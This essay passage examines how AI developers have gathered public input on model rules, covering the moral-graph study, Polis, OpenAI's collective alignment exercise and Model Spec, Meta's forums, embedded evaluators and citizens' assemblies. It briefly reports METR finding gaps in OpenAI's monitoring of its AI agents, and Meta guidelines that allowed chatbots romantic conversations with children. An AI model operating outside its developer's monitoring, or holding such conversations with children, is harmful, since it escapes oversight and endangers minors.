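Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024) argue in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?* that the statements people approve on Polis are too vague to guide a model. Two people can agree that AI should be honest and mean different things by it. To build their alternative, called a moral graph, the researchers ask people which values would be wiser in a particular situation.

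They recruited 500 Americans, matched to the population by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three questions that a user might ask a chatbot. One came from a Christian girl considering an abortion, another from a parent whose son refused to do his homework, and the third was about the weapons used in the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. The process took about 15 minutes:

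1. A chatbot built on GPT-4 asked what an AI should consider in its reply. If someone answered with a slogan, the chatbot asked about choices they had made in their own life and what they had paid attention to.
2. It summarised the answer as a "values card", which the participant could edit. One card was about helping the person find people with more life experience who could offer perspective.
3. GPT-4 wrote short stories about someone who moves from one value to another, and participants judged whether that person had become wiser.
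4. Where a majority thought so, the team drew an arrow from the first value to the second for that kind of situation.

This produced 85 values and 100 arrows. The team then ranked the values with PageRank, which Google developed to rank web pages. A value ranks high if arrows lead to it from other high-ranking values.

Polis would be used to find a statement about abortion that every opinion group could accept. The moral graph can instead rank a value highly even if few people thought of it, as long as others recognise it as an improvement on theirs. The main example is "Informed Autonomy", the value that came up most often in 60 conversations with participants who had considered or had an abortion. It rose in the ranking as the team counted more participants' votes, but fell slightly when they counted only direct votes. The team takes this as a sign that the method can identify expertise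 without anyone choosing experts beforehand. But this is one value on one question, and it appeared in only about 13 of the 60 conversations.

When the team showed participants where their own value had ended up in the moral graph, 89 per cent thought its position was fair. The team also ran Polis exercises with comparable samples, and the moral graph got better ratings on every question relevant to legitimacy. But the team had invented the moral graph, and participants were rating only the procedure. The team had not yet trained a model on the graph, so nobody could say whether participants would like the result.

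The method gives a language model considerable influence. GPT-4 conducted the interviews and wrote the stories, and the team told it to make each change of values look like a plausible gain in wisdom. Some participants may have agreed just because the story was persuasive. Klingefjord and colleagues acknowledge this risk and suggest using real people's accounts in future.

Someone who believes abortion is murder might feel that a card about life experience misses the point, but in the survey, people who started with ideological answers were no less likely to say that the process captured what they cared about. The team presents the graph as an alternative to adding up votes, but a majority still decides each arrow and a formula still combines the arrows, so another formula could rank the values differently.

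### Recording disagreement

Both methods try to find common ground, but the result also applies to users who disagree with it. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) describes the 2023 experiment as a kind of majority rule, where principles chosen by most participants would govern the model for everyone. Polis's score reduces this effect, but at the cut-off Anthropic used, more than a quarter of one group could have rejected a principle that still went into the constitution.

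*Living constitutions* (Beltoft, Vistrup and colleagues, 2026) proposes writing such disagreements into the document, using a possible Danish national model as an example. Each provision would be marked as settled, contested or deliberately left open. A contested provision would include the main wording and at least one minority version, with a note of who proposed each and why. To qualify, a disagreement would have to survive informed discussion, be shared by a group, not just held by individuals, and be about values rather than facts.

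Unlike Polis, this method keeps losing positions visible. If the same group lost in every revision, outsiders could see it and ask why. Developers could also use the minority versions, perhaps by training the model to present several views on a contested subject, follow the main wording unless a particular service needs another version, or refer the question to a human.

Beltoft and colleagues tested the procedure only in a computer simulation. The constitution stayed stable even when half of the simulated citizens acted in bad faith, as long as three-quarters of the committee revising it acted in good faith. Finding such a committee is probably the harder problem, and the simulation starts with one already in place. The proposal also leaves the model's behaviour on contested questions to whoever trains and deploys it, so the developer could still have the final say on the subjects that divide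 people most.

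## What AI developers did with public input, and who can check

Anthropic trained only a small experimental model on the public constitution of 2023. But when it released its Claude 3 models in March 2024, it credited the experiment in the accompanying technical document for a new principle on respect for disability rights. This is probably the clearest case of a developer using a principle from the public to train a deployed model. Anthropic does not appear to have published a comparison of Claude 3 with and without the principle, so its effect is unknown.

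The principle may not have lasted either, since Anthropic's January 2026 constitution does not mention the experiment, as Abiri noted. The company said it had asked outside experts and earlier versions of Claude for comments. The new text includes some of what the participants wanted, such as honesty, but staff would have included that anyway.

### OpenAI's grants

OpenAI began by paying outsiders to develop methods for gathering public input. In May 2023 its non-profit arm offered ten grants of $100,000 each for experiments in deciding democratically what rules AI systems should follow, "within the bounds defined by the law" (OpenAI, *Democratic inputs to AI*, 2023). It received nearly 1,000 applications from 113 countries, and the winners included the team behind the moral graph.

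OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI grant program* (2024) summarises the grant teams' findings, which suggest that a single survey could mislead. Many teams saw public opinion change frequently, sometimes from one day to the next. Some found that people recruited online were more optimistic about AI than other people. A team from the Philippine news organisation Rappler struggled to transcribe discussions because speech recognition software handled Filipino languages badly.

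The Collective Dialogues team produced guidelines for chatbots that more than 72 per cent of Democrats, Independents and Republicans supported, even on vaccines. But in every session, the majority outvoted a few people who thought it wrong to stop an assistant from answering certain questions. On average, 85 per cent of participants supported a clause requiring regular policy updates as AI's abilities change.

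The grants did not commit OpenAI to adopting any of these rules. In January 2024 the company promised a "Collective Alignment" team to build a system for putting public input into its models. The team published its main exercise 19 months later.

### A thousand people and the Model Spec

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes how about 1,000 people in 19 countries judged possible answers from a chatbot. A third lived in the United States, and all could read English. The process had five steps:

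1. OpenAI prepared prompts on matters where people might reasonably disagree, using principles from its Model Spec.
2. Participants ranked four answers to each prompt, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good answer. They could add criteria of their own.
3. An AI model, the "Model Spec Ranker", ranked the same answers according to the Spec.
4. A researcher and a second, automated process looked for places where people and the ranker disagreed, and proposed changes to the text.
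5. OpenAI's internal reviewers decided which changes to accept.

OpenAI did not require participants to read its Model Spec, and did not ask them whether the proposed changes reflected what they meant. It lists this among the study's limitations.

People agreed with the ranker about 80 per cent of the time, which OpenAI took as broad support for the Spec. The figure is hard to interpret. If the ranker was choosing between pairs of answers, random guesses would have matched people's choices 50 per cent of the time. The ranker had also learned from data on human preferences, so it might have agreed with people often even without the Spec. Running the ranker without the Spec would show how much the Spec contributed.

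The sample wasn't random, and the participants divided their attention among nearly 1,000 prompts. These problems matter more than the sample's small size relative to the world's population, which OpenAI acknowledges. A random sample of 1,000 can measure opinion to within about three percentage points, however large the population. But *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of only about 17 people per prompt, so even with random selection, the margin of error for one prompt would be about 24 points. The exercise could find patterns across many prompts, but it could not show whether Kenyans and Americans disagreed about a particular answer.

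### What OpenAI changed and what it refused

The clearest disagreements with the Spec concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a consultancy's summary of the exercise, gives these decisions:

| What participants favoured | Decision | OpenAI's reason |
|---|---|---|
| Political content for a broad audience, whatever the topic or politician | Adopted | It clarified an existing rule |
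| Political content tailored to particular people or groups | Not adopted | Risk of targeting individuals on a large scale |
| Erotica for consenting adults | Deferred | Consistent with OpenAI's intentions, but safeguards needed more work |

The change OpenAI adopted was modest. The old rule already allowed "general persuasive political content" that did not exploit the characteristics of an individual or group to manipulate them. The new wording kept that condition and made clear that the content could be about any politician, party or campaign. OpenAI calls a change a clarification when participants want something that already fits its principles. It also warned that it was less likely to accept changes to the rules with the highest authority, which users and developers cannot override.

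Refusing tailored political content is easy to defend, because someone who ranks four answers to one voter's question can't see what would happen if a campaign sent a million such messages. OpenAI itself notes that participants judged each case without weighing wider effects, but the company had designed the exercise that way. A panel with two days to discuss election manipulation might have reached the same conclusion as the reviewers, and its support would have counted for more than theirs.

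OpenAI publicly explained why it turned down popular proposals. That was more of an answer than Snohomish County's assembly appears to have received so far, but OpenAI was not obliged to give one and could choose how much to explain.

OpenAI updated the Spec on 12 September 2025, about two weeks after reporting the results. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* attribute clearer language in two sections and "several other improvements" to the exercise. Most of the update, including new rules for AI agents that take actions online, had other origins.

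### Checking whether the model changed

An outsider could test the political rule by giving the same requests to a model from before September 2025 and to a later one. Anyone with an account can question a chatbot, but a welfare applicant cannot run test cases through a city's algorithm. OpenAI also made testing easier by releasing the participants' data. Hitzig and colleagues turned the participants' comments into about 15,000 criteria and used them to score answers. One criterion was presenting both sides of a debate about universal basic income.

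Each criterion's score is its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. A criterion that 16 people rate at 6 therefore scores 12, only slightly more than the 10 for a criterion that one person adds and rates at 10. A shorter version of the data avoids this by keeping at most four highly rated, compatible criteria per prompt, which favours the dominant views in the group.

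In a follow-up with 982 people, most of them from the original exercise, participants preferred the answer with the higher score a little over 60 per cent of the time. The scores are good enough to detect a large change in a model's behaviour but might miss a small one. A difference between two models also wouldn't show that public input had caused it, because OpenAI changes many things between releases. OpenAI also withdraws old models. It removed GPT-4o and the original GPT-5 from ChatGPT in February 2026, although software developers could still use them at the time.

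The company updated the Spec again in October and December 2025 and in August 2026. The main additions covered mental health, emotional reliance on chatbots, and teenagers, subjects on which parents and young people could have contributed a lot. The company did not mention a new round of public input in any of the three update notices.

### Meta's community forums

Meta gives participants more time to think. In its community forums, people study briefing material, talk in groups of eight to ten on a platform with an AI moderator, and question experts. They answer a survey before and after, so the organisers can see how their opinions changed. Stanford University's Deliberative Democracy Lab helps to design the forums and publishes the results. Meta lists three on generative AI:

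| Date | Countries | People | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2023 | Brazil, Germany, Spain, US | 1,545 | What principles should guide generative AI's engagement with users? |
| October 2024 | India, Turkey, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, South Africa | 887 | How should AI agents offer proactive, personalised experiences, and how should they and users interact? |
| November 2025 | India, US | 503 | How should AI agents be used, and where do users see most value in them? |

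The November 2025 forum was an industry-wide event, not one for Meta alone.

Social Media Today reported that majorities in each country in the 2023 forum thought AI's impact had been positive. Participants also accepted chatbots that remember past conversations or seem human, as long as users know. *Meta Community Forum Results Analysis* (Chang, Ciesla and colleagues, 2024) gives the full results. Stanford's role makes it harder for Meta to publish only the findings it likes, which is an advantage over OpenAI's exercise.

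Stanford's involvement doesn't solve the problem of who sets the agenda. The 2024 question was how agents should be proactive and personalised, though some people might not want them to be either. The 2025 question, about value, resembled market research. Meta also considers a topic suitable only if it affects "an entire governance category, not just a single product". That rule may produce better discussions, but it keeps the forums from examining any one system in detail.

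Meta names one product change that followed from a forum. After a 2022 forum on bullying in the metaverse, its virtual-reality platform, the company added "mute assist", which detects speech automatically, to the tools for people who build virtual worlds there. Meta promises to report each forum's impact over time, but its page, last updated in March 2026, lists no change to an AI model. While the 2023 results were still unpublished, a Meta representative named Rose told Democracy Technologies that the company would "figure out how we best bring these types of democratic inputs into our system".

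Journalists got a faster result in August 2025, when Reuters obtained internal Meta guidelines that allowed the company's chatbots to have romantic conversations with children. Meta confirmed that the document was real and said it had removed those passages after Reuters asked about them. Stanford CDDRL's *Let the Public Govern AI* describes the episode as a reminder that small groups still write such rules in private. By then, Meta had run two forums on how its AI should treat people.

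### Four questions for each company

| | Who set the agenda? | Did the company owe a reply? | Can outsiders confirm a change in a deployed model? | Did it ask again after updates? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2023 | Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project | No | One principle in Claude 3, effect unknown | Apparently not |
| OpenAI, 2025 | OpenAI | No, but it gave one | Partly, by testing old and new models | Not for the Spec updates up to August 2026 |
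| Meta, 2023–25 | Meta, with Stanford's help | No, but it promises progress reports | It names no change to check | It held new forums on new questions |

Google does not appear to have run an exercise of this kind for its Gemini models.

None of the companies asked the public whether it should build more powerful models, or how quickly. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, cites a poll in which 57 per cent of Americans favoured immediate federal regulation and 63 per cent favoured a pause in AI development and data centre construction. *Why most efforts towards democratic AI fall short* makes a related criticism of the 2023 experiment, whose participants had to accept everything outside the constitution as given. A company that follows the public's advice on tone and political balance may make a better chatbot, but that advice doesn't cover the decisions that worry many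 people most.

### Constitutions and safety reports as disclosure

A published constitution is like a register entry in that the operator writes it, decides what to leave out, and can revise it without anyone's permission. The same is true of safety reports, in which developers describe how they tested a new model. According to OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), any employee can propose a change to the Model Spec, and a group from several departments approves the final version. The company says public feedback has led to many changes.

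The Spec is much better than most register entries. It gives reasons and worked examples, and OpenAI publishes a log of changes, whereas readers of the American inventory have to work out the changes themselves. But the Spec describes how OpenAI intends its models to behave, and OpenAI acknowledges that they do not fully follow it. OpenAI usually aims to keep the text up to three months ahead of the models' actual behaviour. Training can also lag behind the text or produce behaviour that contradicts it, and it cannot cover every situation.

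In March 2026 OpenAI released a set of tests for compliance with the Spec, and results showing improvement over time. Amsterdam's register entry for its address checks would be far more useful if it included similar tests and results. However, OpenAI wrote both the rules and the tests, and it used only a few examples for each rule. It also acknowledges that newer models look slightly better partly because it judged older ones by rules written after their release.

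A product can change while its constitution stays the same. On 10 January 2026 OpenAI reduced the thinking time of one of its models, and accidentally also reduced a setting meant for the hardest questions. It restored that setting on 4 February and explained the mistake. Users might have noticed worse answers in the meantime, but they could not have learned why from the Spec.

Like government registers, which leave out some systems, Anthropic's constitution also has exemptions. It covers the company's general-access Claude models but not some models for specialised uses.

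### Experts with access inside the companies

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised independent evaluators ongoing access similar to what employees have, which would let them see much more than the company publishes. Sam Altman of OpenAI made the same promise within hours.

Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026) that it had given this access to six people from METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. Anthropic cannot veto their reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators see less and have more limited rights to publish. A month later, OpenAI named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as its assessors in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them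 to delay publication.

These arrangements do much better on the first two conditions of oversight than anything else the companies offer. Outsiders with the skills to judge a system can learn how it works before its release. Their power to make the company answer is less certain, and they cannot make the company stop.

Anthropic compares the METR staff to the examiners whom regulators station inside banks. But a bank doesn't choose its examiners, and their regulator can restrict the bank's business. METR can only write reports and threaten to leave. That may give it considerable influence over a company that markets itself on safety, since a public walkout would be embarrassing. It would have less influence if the company were under pressure to release a model before a competitor.

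Limits on publication matter most when a finding is inconvenient for the company. A company has good reason to remove details that would help an attacker or reveal a trade secret, but outsiders can't easily tell those cuts from ones that spare it embarrassment. A delay can also mean that a warning is published after the release it was about. Evaluators could reduce these problems by marking every cut and stating how long the company asked them to wait.

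In October 2026, METR reported that OpenAI's system for monitoring its own AI agents had gaps, and that some training runs had no monitoring when testing began. OpenAI has since said it monitors every training run of its most capable models. The timing suggests that giving METR access for testing helped, though OpenAI may have already planned the change.

These experts answer to their own organisations, not to the public. They could still check whether a change the public asked for reached the model, which participants in OpenAI's exercise cannot do. Nothing the two companies have announced appears to give them that task.

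### A global assembly on the pace of AI

Some proposals would give the public power over developers instead of only surveying its opinions. In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (September 2026), Landemore and Audrey Tang called for a citizens' assembly that would reflect humanity's diversity and be independent of AI companies and national governments.

Landemore and Tang's argument uses the stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts, but each can catch a hare alone. A hunter who doesn't trust the others to stay will go after a hare instead. They argue that companies and governments would similarly all prefer a shared slowdown to a dangerous race, but each fears that its rivals will carry on.

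Suppose a shared slowdown is worth 10 to a company, racing is worth 6 whatever the others do, and slowing down alone is worth nothing. If p is the chance that everyone else slows down, the company gains by slowing down when:

10p > 6, so p > 0.6

With one rival that is 90 per cent likely to keep its word, slowing down is clearly better for the company. With five such rivals, the chance that all of them keep their word is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent, so the company races. Nobody in this example wants a race, but a little doubt about each rival is enough to start one. Better information about what the others are doing could prevent the race.

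Landemore and Tang therefore want both verification and a witness that every side believes. Evaluators like METR can supply some of the verification. But a rival company has little reason to trust people whom an American company invited to judge it by the company's own safety thresholds, and the Chinese government has even less. An independent assembly is meant to be a more credible witness.

The argument depends on the assumed payoffs. If a company could get a payoff of 12 by racing while everyone else slowed down, it would do better by racing whatever its rivals did, and reassurance would not help. Landemore and Tang think a temporary lead is worth less than safety for everyone, but an executive who expects the lead to be permanent may disagree. The assembly would also depend on evaluators for its facts, since its members could not tell for themselves whether a company was secretly training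 a larger model.

An older proposal came after OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023 and took him back within days. In *We need to democratize AI*, Landemore and Tasioulas argued that citizens' assemblies should hold AI companies to account. According to Democracy Without Borders, they suggested that a global citizens' assembly replace OpenAI's appointed board members or sit alongside them. Of all these ideas, this one comes closest to direct control of an operator. But the board that dismissed Altman also had formal control, and it could not keep him out.

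### A voice at the UN and a constitution with courts

The Citizens' Track on AI is a campaign to make community assemblies and global citizen deliberation part of international AI governance. Its supporters include the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, and Missions Publiques, which works on citizen panels. The campaign launched a white paper in July 2026, around the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva, and later that month sent recommendations for the next Dialogue. In September it held workshops on a toolkit for local assemblies.

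The campaign could give people in countries without large AI companies a hearing they would not otherwise get. But an assembly that reported to the UN dialogue would be advising a forum where governments and others exchange views, and that forum cannot bind developers.

*Public Constitutional AI* (Abiri, 2024) proposes a process with more legal force. Citizens would deliberate on the principles that govern AI models, and the resulting constitution would draw its authority from those citizens, not from a company. "AI courts" would apply the principles to particular cases, and developers would use the decisions in training.

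The courts are the most useful part of the proposal. Participants in 2023 could approve a principle about respect but had no say in what it meant when a user asked for something disrespectful. A court could settle such cases one at a time and explain its decisions. A legislature would have to create the courts and compel companies to follow their rulings. The proposal would also have to work for a model used in a hundred countries, many of which would want a different constitution.

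### Speed, expertise, jurisdiction and capture

Citizens deliberate slowly, while AI companies release models every few weeks. *Leaping Beyond the Intelligence Curse* argues that panels can reconvene quickly enough to keep up. It cites the ten panels of randomly chosen Europeans that EU institutions have organised, which show that people from many countries can deliberate together but provide little evidence about speed. *What an AI citizens assembly should and should not decide* has a better answer, which is to leave urgent technical incidents to others and ask an assembly what society values and how much risk it will accept.

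The same division of labour answers part of the objection that ordinary people lack expertise. People can decide whether faster medical research is worth a small chance of disaster without understanding a model's architecture. But technical choices often involve political ones, as Amsterdam's choice of a fairness measure did. If experts alone decide how to estimate the chance of disaster, they can largely determine whether a model passes the public's test. An assembly would need its own advisers and the right to ask why they and the company's advisers disagree.

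Jurisdiction is a harder problem, because a company that dislikes one country's assembly can train its models in another. *Democratic AI is Possible* (2024), which proposes a scale for judging how democratic such efforts are, lists the ability to choose a convenient jurisdiction among the obstacles, along with the pace of change and market pressure. Governments can respond by regulating what companies sell in their markets, wherever those companies are based, as the EU does in its AI Act. *Developments in the Law*, from the Harvard Law Review, proposes "co-governance", in which everyone with a stake would take part in the regulatory process. Either route could give public advice legal force within one market, but would not reach a model that a company uses only internally in another country.

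Random selection makes an assembly's members hard to bribe or lobby in advance, and supporters argue that this protects the assembly from capture. But a company can still influence the outcome if it writes the question, funds the event and helps prepare the briefing material. To prevent this, an independent body would have to take over those jobs, with money that developers could not withdraw after an unwelcome answer.

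The Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI and Democratic Publics* argues that research on AI and democracy focuses too much on temporary panels and too little on lasting publics. Trade unions, patient groups and campaign organisations are less representative than a random sample, but they last longer. Once an assembly disbands, someone else has to notice if a developer quietly drops the rule its members asked for.
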